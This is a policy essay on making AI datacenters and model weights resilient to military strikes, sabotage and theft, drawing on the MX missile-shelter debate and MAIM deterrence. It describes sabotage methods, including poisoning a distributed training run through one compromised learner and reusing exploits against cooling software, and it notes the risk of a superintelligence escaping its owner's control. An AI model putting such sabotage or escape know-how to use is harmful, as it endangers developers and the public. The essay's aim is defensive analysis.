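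Douillard and colleagues tested how well the method copes with breakdowns by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for data parallelism, even when data parallelism could drop the broken machines and carry on.

This is encouraging for a defender. If an attack destroyed five of 23 equal sites halfway through a 100-day run, the remaining 18 could finish in about 64 more days instead of 50. But the simulated failures were random and temporary. A saboteur would choose targets, and the synchroniser is an obvious one. Google runs it on ordinary processors because they seldom fail, but that reliability would not protect it from a bomb.

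Covert sabotage could also spread from one site to the rest. The synchroniser gives more weight to learners that report having processed more data, so an attacker who controlled one learner could overstate its data count and send harmful updates to the shared model. An owner would have to check each learner's updates before merging them, or the damage would reach the other sites within a few steps.

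Splitting a training run across sites can waste compute. Epoch AI calculates that going from one DiLoCo node to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same loss recurs with every eightfold increase, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single site. In that case, the loss would be large for a government trying to hide a run in thousands of small buildings, but much smaller for a company with eight large campuses.

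The loss may be even smaller in long runs. When Douillard and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model, the eight-learner version was slightly worse than the ordinary one when trained on 26 billion tokens, but slightly better when trained on 1.3 trillion. They compared the two methods on models of up to nine billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, so the loss for a frontier model is still uncertain.

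### What companies do today

Microsoft has connected its Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they can work on the same training job, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. It plans to add more sites and has laid or bought 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network. Microsoft chose distant locations because it needed land and power, not for security. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) also says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space at any single facility.

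OpenAI used several clusters to train GPT-4.5. It says it trains frontier models both at Abilene and on Microsoft's Fairwater machines, though this does not mean a single run spans the two. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, across two datacenters about 1,000 kilometres apart and compared the result with training on 3,072 chips at one site. By contrast, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips.

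Smaller companies can now buy a similar service. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that joins two datacenters 83 kilometres apart, which customers use as one cluster. This would help if one building burned down, but an enemy whose drones could reach one could probably reach the other.

Volunteers and start-ups disperse compute the furthest, training models over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that their largest runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier runs. The compute used by these projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

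Companies that can get enough power still prefer a single campus. Epoch AI says this is partly because dispersal adds points of failure, complicates engineering and requires separate permits in each state. A single campus can also run any training method, while a future method might need faster communication than a dispersed network allows. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to spread runs above 10 gigawatts over sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. That dispersal would leave perhaps a dozen large, conspicuous targets rather than hundreds of small ones.

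### How much a strike would delay a country

Even if each company concentrates its chips, a country's total compute is already fairly dispersed. In December 2025 the world's largest AI datacenters each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 per cent of the global total, according to Epoch AI. A strike on one of them could ruin a training run but would barely reduce American computing capacity.

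One model estimates how much attacks on compute would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything. It starts with the compute needed to train AI that reaches certain milestones, such as matching the best human AI researchers. It combines a forecast of each country's chips with a model of how extra compute speeds up the development of better algorithms. It then removes some of a country's chips and calculates how much later that country reaches each milestone.

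Destroying even 90 per cent of a country's existing chips delays its AI development only a little, because each year's new chips outnumber those of the year before. Attacking the few factories that make and package advanced chips can cause a delay up to nearly ten times as long. Such attacks work best years before a country is close to superintelligence, because by that point it has already installed most of the chips it needs. But that early, governments have the least evidence that the danger is real.

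An attack's effects last longer if it hits factories as well as datacenters. The most powerful option is to keep attacking after the first strike and destroy 90 per cent of all new compute every month, which amounts to a long war. Across the scenarios, an attack during the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. Even a more limited campaign would involve several dozen targets, and the attacker might have to hit several halls or power connections at each.

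The defender can recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives the leading developer 90 per cent of surviving and new chips, and the developer uses them all for research. This nearly offsets the effect of the combined strike on datacenters and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

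For example, suppose the leading developer owns a quarter of the country's chips and uses 63 per cent of them for research and the rest for customers. Its research then uses about 16 per cent of the national total. If an attack destroys 80 per cent of all chips and the government gives the developer 90 per cent of the remainder, the developer has 18 per cent of the original total. The attacker would have to destroy more than about 82 per cent to leave the developer with less compute for research than before. The country would be far poorer, since almost every other use of AI would stop.

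The results depend heavily on some favourable assumptions about the defender:

- The government keeps racing and pays for new datacenters, even if investors and insurers refuse to.
- Compute growth continues on its forecast path, and better algorithms continue to reduce the compute needed.
- The surviving chips are equally useful wherever they are and whoever built the site.

The attacker in the model also targets only chips and chip factories. It doesn't kill researchers, steal weights or attack the power grid. The model relies on incomplete data about Chinese sites and puts China's share of compute at about 14 per cent, falling to 9 per cent by the time of the attack. A country with that little compute would find it harder to replace its losses, especially because many of its chips are smuggled. But the model's author thought China would find it almost impossible to strike the United States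 first, because China would have to hit more targets at a greater distance.

The assumption about surviving chips matters most for dispersal. Experiments can run at separate sites, but one large training run spread across sites requires either very fast dedicated links or low-communication methods such as DiLoCo. Developers have publicly tested those methods only on models much smaller than frontier models. The leading developer would also have to copy its weights to sites built by other companies, when foreign spies would have strong reason to steal them.

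### Sites in other countries

A company that builds a datacenter abroad puts it on a different power grid and possibly out of reach of an enemy that threatens its other datacenters, so one attack is less likely to disable them all. Companies mostly build abroad for other reasons. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, cites slow grid connections and local moratoriums in the United States. Some foreign governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and large subsidies. Datacenters that answer customers' questions also work better near those customers, while training can be almost anywhere.

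Brookings describes four risks of hosting American datacenters abroad. The first is that foreign intelligence services, other groups or insiders may steal weights or chips, and standalone chips such as the H100 are small enough to smuggle. The second is that the host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how the site operates. Even close allies' laws may conflict with American interests. The third is dependence, because a host with a large share of American compute could use it as leverage in a dispute, and moving the datacenters would take years. The fourth is physical attack, as in the Gulf, and no agreement with the host can guarantee that a site will survive a war between the host and its neighbour.

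These risks can outweigh the benefit of distance. If a foreign site has a 15 per cent yearly chance of a breach, adding it to a home site with a 5 per cent chance raises the overall chance from 5 to 19 per cent. The foreign site would also be a poor refuge if war were more likely in its region than in the United States.

Brookings therefore asks which work can go to which country, rather than whether to build abroad. Its paper sets the agenda for nine months of research and does not estimate how likely any of the risks are. Google, which builds datacenters abroad, funds the project through its charitable arm. One sensible rule would be to keep unreleased models and research at home and send older models overseas, since their theft would do less damage. Brookings says overseas sites for developing frontier models are the riskiest kind, but the 2025 agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia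 could put frontier AI datacenters in the region where Iran attacked.

### Many sites with few usable copies

The simplest compromise is to spread out only the work that doesn't need the best weights. Outlying sites can prepare data, run software tests or train smaller models, while the most valuable weights stay in a few guarded buildings. But some work that is easy to spread out does need those weights. Modern training often has a model attempt millions of problems and learn from the successful attempts. Epoch AI describes a project that spread this work over more than 800 computers, which is easy because they rarely need to communicate. Each computer needs access to the model's weights, however, so dispersing compute this way makes the weights much harder to keep secret.

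Training across several sites also conflicts with the rules for protecting weights. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners exchange pieces of the model itself through the synchroniser, so a spy who could read the traffic for 24 steps would have the whole model. An owner could limit outgoing traffic to 500 kilobits per second, so that a two-terabyte file would take about a year to leave. Under that limit, one round of updates for a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would take about 167 days to send, even at four bits per parameter.

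Daily couriers, as suggested in the draft SL5 standard, would probably be too slow for this method. At 4.8 seconds per step, a day is 18,000 steps, 36 times the longest gap between synchronizations found workable in the original DiLoCo paper. Sites within a few hours of each other by road could exchange drives more often, but they would be less dispersed.

An owner can also give each site only some of the model's layers, so that no site holds all the weights. The sites pass their intermediate results along a chain. Epoch AI explains that this suits large models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passing between sites but quadruples the computation. The start-up Pluralis has compressed this data up to 100-fold and used the method to train an eight-billion-parameter model.

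If four sites each hold a quarter of the model and the odds are the same as before, the chance of a thief breaching all four in a year is about one in 160,000. But the chance of all four surviving an attack is only 6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single site, so the owner would need encrypted backups of every part and spare chips to run them.

A thief could steal the parts one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a defence that keeps transforming the parts, so those taken at different times don't fit together. Repairing a mismatched copy took at least about 80 per cent of the compute needed to train the model normally, and with some transformations it took as much as training from scratch. The defence would not stop a thief who breached every site at once, because the parts in use at any one time have to match for the model to work. Brown and colleagues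 also realigned one layer of a model protected by a related kind of rearrangement, so a better repair method might need much less compute.

Stored copies of the weights are easier to protect. An owner can encrypt the weights, put the encrypted file in many places, and split the key among several vaults using secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. The owner chooses how many pieces are needed to rebuild the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The table uses five vaults and the same odds of destruction and theft as before.

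| Pieces needed to rebuild the key | Owner can still rebuild it after an attack | Thief gets enough pieces in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 0.1% |

Secret sharing that requires two pieces out of five makes both loss and theft less likely than keeping one copy at one site, where the chances are 50 and 5 per cent respectively. The improvement depends on the vaults having different guards and locks, since a thief who can open all of them at once gets as much as he would from a single vault. Secret sharing also doesn't protect the copies running on chips.

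Secret sharing lets an owner disperse chips without dispersing usable weights. Most sites could be reserves that do other work in peacetime and receive the best model only if the main site was lost. Sending a 3.6-terabyte file over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take about 48 minutes. If each reserve site already had the encrypted file, the owner would only have to send the key, which would take under a second. The rules for releasing the key would then need as much protection as the weights, because a thief could fake an emergency to obtain it, and an attacker could cut off the people authorised to send it.

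## Testing the missile arithmetic on datacenters

The missile comparison amounts to an argument about cost:

- An AI campus, like a missile base, is expensive and fixed in place, and a hostile government may want to destroy it.
- The attacker has to spend something on every target.
- The defender succeeds if enough of the asset survives.
- The defender should therefore choose the strategy with the best cost-exchange ratio, the one that makes the attacker spend most for each dollar of defence.

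In 1979 this reasoning favoured the MX shelters, because the Soviet Union would have had to spend up to 2.7 times as much as the United States to keep up. Datacenters are also expensive and fixed in place, so we can price decoys for them in the same way.

### What 22 decoy datacenters would cost

Suppose a campus costs C, and a share f of that pays for the buildings, power and cooling, which a satellite can see. The rest pays for chips and networks, which a decoy doesn't need. Building one real campus and n − 1 identical-looking decoys then costs C × (1 + (n − 1) × f).

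Epoch AI estimates that installing a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion, including $12 billion for buildings, land and utility connections, which makes f about 0.32. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Bank of America's researchers put the computing equipment at about 80 per cent of the total, which would make f about 0.2.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a $9.0 billion campus in Nebraska with 237 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Using Epoch AI's figure for their share of the total, the buildings, power and cooling cost about $2.8 billion. Matching the MX's odds of one real site in 23 would require 22 decoys, which would cost about $63 billion. The total would be $72 billion, eight times the price of the campus. If f is 0.2, the total is still $49 billion.

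To fool infrared satellites, each decoy would also have to run heaters day and night. Epoch AI assumes that an American AI datacenter pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs at 71 per cent of capacity on average and uses another 14 per cent for cooling and other overheads. On those figures, a copy of the Omaha campus would draw about 192 megawatts and cost $140 million a year in electricity. All 22 copies would cost $3.1 billion a year and draw 4.2 gigawatts, about the output of four nuclear power plants.

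Because buildings last longer than chips, comparing construction costs slightly overstates the relative cost of a decoy. Epoch AI's cost model spreads each purchase over the life of the asset, which comes to about 24 per cent of the price per year for servers and 13 per cent for buildings. On that basis, a decoy of the Omaha campus would cost about $510 million a year, including electricity, and the real campus about $2 billion.

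The same calculation gives a very different result for the MX. Soule and Davison estimated that 5,500 extra shelters would add up to $14 billion, or about $2.5 million each. If the shelters in their basic system cost the same, the rest of that system would have cost about $67 million per missile.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one decoy, as a share of the real thing | Cost of 23 sites, compared with one |
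|---|---|---|
| Datacenter construction, Epoch AI | 32% | 7.9 times |
| Datacenter construction, Bank of America | 20% | 5.4 times |
| Datacenter, yearly cost with electricity | 25% | 6.6 times |
| MX missile and shelter | 4% | 1.8 times |

Decoys made sense for the MX because an empty shelter cost little compared with a missile, and an idle missile was easy to imitate. The Air Force's measures to disguise the missiles' signatures would have cost about $165,000 per shelter over the life of the system, while a decoy datacenter would use $165,000 worth of electricity in about ten hours.

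An owner could save money by running the decoys' heaters at a fifth of full power, but a rival that measured the heat accurately or compared cooling towers, electricity records and chip deliveries would detect the imitation. The decoys would also have to grow with the real site. Epoch AI expects the Omaha campus to reach 395 megawatts in 2028, and matching that would add about $1.9 billion to the price of each decoy.

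Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that delay costs datacenter owners more than high electricity prices or the loss of tax breaks. In their model, opening a 100-megawatt American datacenter a year late costs about $550 million over its life. In North America, large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, and large new power users often wait for a grid connection. Building 22 decoys would take equipment that the owner most needs for its real datacenters.

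### The cost-exchange ratio

A decoy of the Omaha campus would cost $2.8 billion, so it would pay for itself only if attacking one more site cost the enemy at least that much.

If Harris and Harris are right that a $30,000 attack could disable a large site, each extra target would cost the defender about 95,000 times as much to add as it would cost the attacker to disable. Their estimate may be far too low for a well-guarded site, but even if an attack took fifty cruise missiles at $2 million each, the defender would still pay 28 times as much.

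Dollar figures leave out the attacker's risk of being identified. A government that sabotages a rival's datacenter probably wants to avoid this, and every additional target gives the victim another chance to catch the saboteurs. If each operation carried a 10 per cent risk of exposure, an attacker that had to hit all 23 sites would face a 91 per cent risk of being exposed at least once. This is the best argument for having many sites, but it applies equally if all of them are real.

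### Real sites do better than decoys

The $72 billion that would pay for one campus and 22 decoys could instead buy eight real campuses. If an attacker could destroy seven sites, one of the eight campuses would survive, while a single campus hidden among decoys would have a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed. The decoys offer better protection only if the attacker can destroy eight sites or more, and in peacetime the eight campuses do eight times as much computing.

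An owner that cannot get enough chips for eight campuses could divide the chips it has among 23 smaller sites, each with about 10 megawatts of computing equipment. Building and power costs rise roughly in line with megawatts, so this might cost little more than one campus, apart from the network and some lost economies of scale. An attacker that destroyed seven sites would remove 30 per cent of the chips. The average loss with the decoys is the same, but they cost about eight times as much.

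The Air Force did not have this option, because a missile split into 23 pieces cannot be launched. Datacenters of 10 megawatts are also close to the size at which satellite images no longer reliably reveal them. But dispersal makes training harder to organise, and it makes theft more likely because more sites hold the weights.

An owner can also avoid paying for decoys by hiding a datacenter in an ordinary factory, as Teague and colleagues expect, because every similar factory in the country then serves as a decoy. The Omaha campus is too large for this because, by Parshall's fivefold rule, it would have to be hidden in a factory using more than a gigawatt.

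### Moving the work instead of the building

A datacenter can't move between sites as an MX missile would have, but its owner can move the work. A company that already stored encrypted weights at several campuses could shift an important training run from one to another, and a rival that had located the run last month would have to locate it again.

This is the cheapest form of the shell game, because the decoy campuses also earn money from customers. But it needs campuses of similar size, and few companies have many of them. Like the Air Force with its trucks, the owner also has to hide the move, in this case by leaving no trace in network traffic or power use.

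Moving a training run means copying the weights, training data and software to a site with enough suitable chips, and sending that site's customers elsewhere. An owner would probably do this a few times per run at most. That may be often enough to hinder a saboteur who needs months to prepare an attack through a supplier or a recruited employee, but it would make little difference to a government with missiles ready to launch and a spy in the company.

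### Warheads run out, but exploits do not

The shelter plan depended on the Soviets running out of warheads. A state attacking datacenters can also run out of missiles and drones, although it can replace drones much faster than nuclear warheads.

Unlike a missile, a cyber attack can be reused. A state that finds a flaw in the software that controls cooling can exploit it at all 23 sites for almost no extra money, until the defender discovers the attack and repairs the flaw. If each use had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the attacker could expect to use the flaw about 20 times. More sites therefore help the defender mainly by giving it more chances to notice an attack. Decoy sites could do this well because intruders there would be easy to recognise, but a decoy server does the same job for a tiny fraction of the price of a decoy building.

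Finding new flaws is also becoming cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before users had received the fixes. Breaking a browser is much easier than breaking into an isolated network. Still, a defence that depends on the enemy having few weapons is unlikely to work against weapons that an AI system can produce on demand.

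### What counts as surviving

An MX missile needed to survive only until it was launched. A Soviet attack would have been over within hours, and the shelters would have done their job even if they were all useless afterwards. A datacenter has to work every day, so chips that survive an attack are useless without a power supply.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt datacenter with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. A six-month outage would cost almost $1.2 billion in revenue. Going by Epoch AI's figures, that is nearly a third of what the site cost to build. An attacker can cause that loss without destroying any chips, and can attack again once the repairs are finished.

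Surviving missiles were also valuable because they could be fired in retaliation. A Soviet leader who expected 100 missiles to survive had a reason not to attack. A datacenter can't hit back, so the prospect of its survival discourages an attack only if the attacker concludes that the strike would not achieve enough.

A defence that saved 100 missiles out of 300 would have been a success. The Office of Technology Assessment sized its larger shelter system, with about 350 missiles, to achieve roughly that. This way of counting fits compute fairly well, because an owner that loses some of its chips still has the others, but it doesn't fit weights, because a single stolen copy gives the thief all of them.

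RAND's researchers thought that a leading cyber power could mount more than a hundred operations a year at the second-highest level of their scale. A developer that faced a hundred such attempts in a year and stopped each one with 99 per cent probability would still have a 63 per cent chance of losing its weights. That figure is too high as a forecast, because the attempts would not really be independent and most of the operations would go to other targets. Even so, a defence against theft has to be much more reliable than a missile shelter system, which would have exceeded the Air Force's hopes by saving 99 per cent of the missiles.

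For the same reason, a cost-exchange ratio is nearly meaningless for weights. The attacker pays for one theft, and it does not matter how many copies it fails to steal. A better measure is Brundage's test of whether stealing a model costs more than building an equivalent one. The answer also depends on how long the stolen model would stay ahead of models the thief could get for free.

### How long the weights need protection

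The MX shelters would have had to keep their secret for decades. A model's weights lose their value far sooner.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best proprietary models on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind when they came out.

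Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that recent open models performed about as well on tests of hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

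A state that steals a released model therefore gains a few months over a state that waits. Some thefts would take longer. Brown and colleagues estimated that a thief would need about 188 days to smuggle compressed weights out through a public chatbot, by which time a free model of similar ability would probably exist.

This could make security less restrictive. If six months of protection were enough, an owner that had capped outgoing data so that copying the weights took a year could double the cap and serve twice as many researchers. If the risk of theft is the same every month, the SL5 supporters' goal of an 80 to 90 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years equals a 95 to 97 per cent chance for six months. On the same assumption, a defence with a 50 per cent chance of lasting two years would have an 84 per cent chance of lasting six months.

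But these gaps are counted from a model's public release, and the weights need protection before then. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. If a developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models took three more months to catch up, the weights would need protection for six months. If the developer never releases a model, there is no public date to count from. A thief might also value an ability that the indexes measure badly.

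A spy who keeps access to a developer's servers can steal each new model as it appears and so stay level with the developer, even as the old models lose value. A three-month lead may also become more valuable if AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors.

Buildings need protection for much longer than any one model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, and the halls last longer. A secure datacenter can protect a series of models, so its owner should spread the cost over all of them rather than judge it against the few months for which each one leads. If the security costs an extra $500 million and protects two new models a year for five years, that is $50 million per model.

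### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can use distillation to get some of a model's abilities without finding or breaking into anything. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, describes how distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

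Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's own researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to companies short of chips because a team can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it many times.

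If each of the 10,750 examples were 1,000 tokens long, the set would take up about 43 megabytes. Under a limit of 500 kilobits per second, it would leave the building in less than 12 minutes, while a two-terabyte weight file would take a year. Hiding the datacenter doesn't help either, because the developer has to tell customers how to reach the service.

However, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the rival still needs chips for training. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A state that wanted to overtake the leader would still have a reason to steal the weights or the research behind them.

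Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Kimi K3.1 Pro offers some evidence for the second view. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Chinese developers released little of note for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and critics took this as a sign that the developers had depended on distillation. In October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which narrowed the gap with the best closed models. 佘 treats this as a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, but it is a weak one because Moonshot could have collected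 answers before the defences tightened or found ways around them.

If distillation explains much of open models' progress, their short lag behind closed models partly reflects how freely American companies sell access. A developer that restricted access might keep its lead for longer, but it would lose customers and have to protect its weights for longer. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, so theft remains the main way to obtain an unreleased one.

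## What each strategy does to rivals, inspectors and the public

When a government puts its leading AI project beyond the reach of attack, even if only to keep it safe, its rivals lose a way to stop a project they fear and may decide to act while they still can. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make other states feel less safe.

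In the Cold War, the effect on rivals depended on what a state protected. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 study, argues that missiles able to survive an attack would make both sides safer, because American leaders could wait out a crisis without fear of losing them and Soviet leaders would gain little by striking first. Shielding cities had the opposite effect, because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first without fearing retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned all but very small missile defences.

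Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think a fortified datacenter would alarm rivals as much as a city shielded from attack would, while critics think it would reassure them as much as a missile that can survive an attack.

### The case for leaving datacenters exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to reach superintelligence alone. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, restates their argument as three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

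1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Once AI systems could do AI research, a small American lead might grow until China could no longer resist. A superintelligence that escaped American control would threaten China too.
2. China would therefore sabotage American AI projects. It could start with cyberattacks, move on to cutting cables and damaging power connections, and in the extreme launch missiles.
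3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three premises hold, neither country can gain by racing ahead. Delaney puts the chances of the premises at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Together they give about a 25 per cent chance that this dynamic would slow AI development by at least six months. These are one analyst's guesses about what will happen, not about what governments should want.

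Hendrycks and colleagues also think governments should want it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable one. If so, states will threaten sabotage whatever anyone proposes, and the practical task is to make those threats less dangerous. MAIM's supporters suggest several measures:

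- Governments should tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses.
- They should show each other enough of what their datacenters do that nobody attacks one that only serves customers.
- They should build large datacenters in remote places, so that a strike would kill few people.
- They should agree not to fortify them.

Putting datacenters in remote places would make a strike on them less likely to start a wider war, and therefore easier to order. This is partly intentional, because a threat only deters if the other side believes it. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM would also have reason to oppose SL5 security, since a rival that can monitor a project and disrupt it by hacking has less need of missiles.

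Hendrycks and colleagues compare an agreement not to fortify datacenters with the ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that they could not stop each other's missiles. But the treaty left each country's population exposed, while both countries kept missiles hidden in submarines so that they could always retaliate. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first and succeed.

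The comparison works better if superintelligence would let its owner ignore other countries' nuclear weapons, as a perfect missile shield would. Delaney reports doubts that it would. Governments can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and dozens of warheads might survive even an attack planned by an early superintelligence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also lasted only as long as both sides wanted it, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

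### False alarms, missed breakthroughs and doubtful threats

MAIM requires each government to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways a government could misjudge this. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and start a needless conflict. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act until China had won.

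Arnold doubts that watching chips and datacenters would prevent either mistake. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. A breakthrough might also happen at any of a dozen or more laboratories, faster than spies could report it. More spying is also dangerous, because a government that catches foreign agents in a laboratory can't easily tell whether they came to measure its progress or steal its work.

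Alarms about a rival's progress could be hard to trust, and concealment could make them less trustworthy without causing more false alarms. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence agencies notice a real one 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of other years. Only about 14 per cent of their alarms would be real. If the rival hid its work well enough to cut the detection rate to 40 per cent, that share would fall to about 8 per cent, and the agencies would miss most breakthroughs.

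Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made a broader case against MAIM in an earlier RAND analysis, which Mazarr summarises, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They argued that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state could also prevent an attack by reaching superintelligence before it came, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. And because nobody could say when a project had become dangerous enough to attack, each government would grow more suspicious of the other.

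Other critics also focus on the missing threshold. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* similarly contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear attack was an obvious event to respond to.

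Delaney replies that vague red lines can still deter. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they are more careful than they would be if NATO countries never shot planes down. Delaney also argues that a state can show where its red lines are by starting with small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before a war. Both arguments are stronger for cyberattacks than for missile strikes, where one misjudgement could be catastrophic. Missile strikes might also achieve little, since destroying even 90 per cent of a country's existing chips caused only a short delay in the model of attacks on compute.

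A government also seems to have little reason to leave its most valuable project exposed on purpose. A datacenter exposed to Chinese sabotage is also exposed to Russian sabotage, and Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. American developers are instead working towards stronger security, and the UAE is considering concrete and interceptors to protect its largest campus. Supporters of MAIM can answer that datacenters are already exposed, that burying them would take years, and that a rival could attack before the work was finished. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of the next few years than as a lasting agreement.

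Some of the critics recommend the opposite policy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep pace with each other, and make their AI infrastructure resilient by hiding, dispersing and hardening it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient American AI industry, combined with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

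Whether protecting datacenters calms or alarms rivals depends largely on how quickly a lead in AI would turn into power. Mazarr expects progress to come in many uneven steps, so no single advance would let one country dominate the rest. In that case, a protected datacenter threatens nobody in particular, and resilience would calm both sides. If AI systems began to improve themselves within months, a rival might see the same protection as preparation for a final push for dominance.

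### Guarding the weights and guarding the building

Hardening against theft and hardening against attack take different options away from a rival. Isolated networks and guarded weights stop a rival from copying the model or disrupting it by hacking, and make the model's progress harder to follow, but they don't make the building harder to bomb.

| Defence | What a rival can no longer easily do | What a rival can still do | Visible from outside? |
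|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks and guarded weights | Steal the model, follow its progress or sabotage it by hacking | Attack power, cooling and buildings | Hardly |
| Blast walls, air defence or burial | Destroy the chips | Spy, steal or tamper with supplies | Yes, often during years of construction |
| Spare parts and on-site power | Keep a site closed for long | Attack again | Partly |
| Hidden datacenters | Find the target | Assume the worst | Only if the secret leaks |
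| Compute spread over many sites | Stop the project with one strike | Spy and steal in more places | Mostly |

Security against theft usually looks less threatening. Developers need it against criminals and competitors, and rival governments also benefit if terrorists cannot steal a dangerous model. Outsiders can barely see it, so satellite images give officials little to worry about. This also means an agreement to keep such security weak would be hard for any government to check. Limits on missile defences were easier to check because those defences needed large, visible radars and launchers.

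Hardening may still have a large effect on a rival's decisions. Delaney points out that if China could steal American weights even late in the race, the American lead might never grow enough to justify an attack. Better security would take away that reassurance and the chance to slow a project by hacking, so the options left to China would be more violent. This effect is smaller if China has too few chips to make good use of a stolen model.

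Some physical defences are easier to explain than others. The strikes in the Gulf are an obvious reason for fences and anti-drone systems. Putting a country's largest training cluster under a mountain is much harder to explain as protection against criminals, because a mountain guards against heavy missiles, which only a powerful state could fire. Rivals would watch the digging for years and know that their chance to strike was running out.

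### Counting missiles without finding them

The MX shelters created a practical problem for arms control. The unratified SALT II treaty of 1979 limited the number of missile launchers, and each side had to be able to use its own satellites to check the other's compliance. Soviet officials therefore needed a way to count the missiles while the Air Force was trying to hide their locations.

The Air Force planned to let the Soviet Union count MX missiles as they entered their shelter clusters. According to the General Accounting Office, workers would assemble the missiles in a separate area that satellites could easily photograph. Special vehicles would then carry them to the clusters on the only roads strong and wide enough. A barrier would close off each cluster of 23 shelters, and moving it to bring in another missile would leave marks that a satellite could see.

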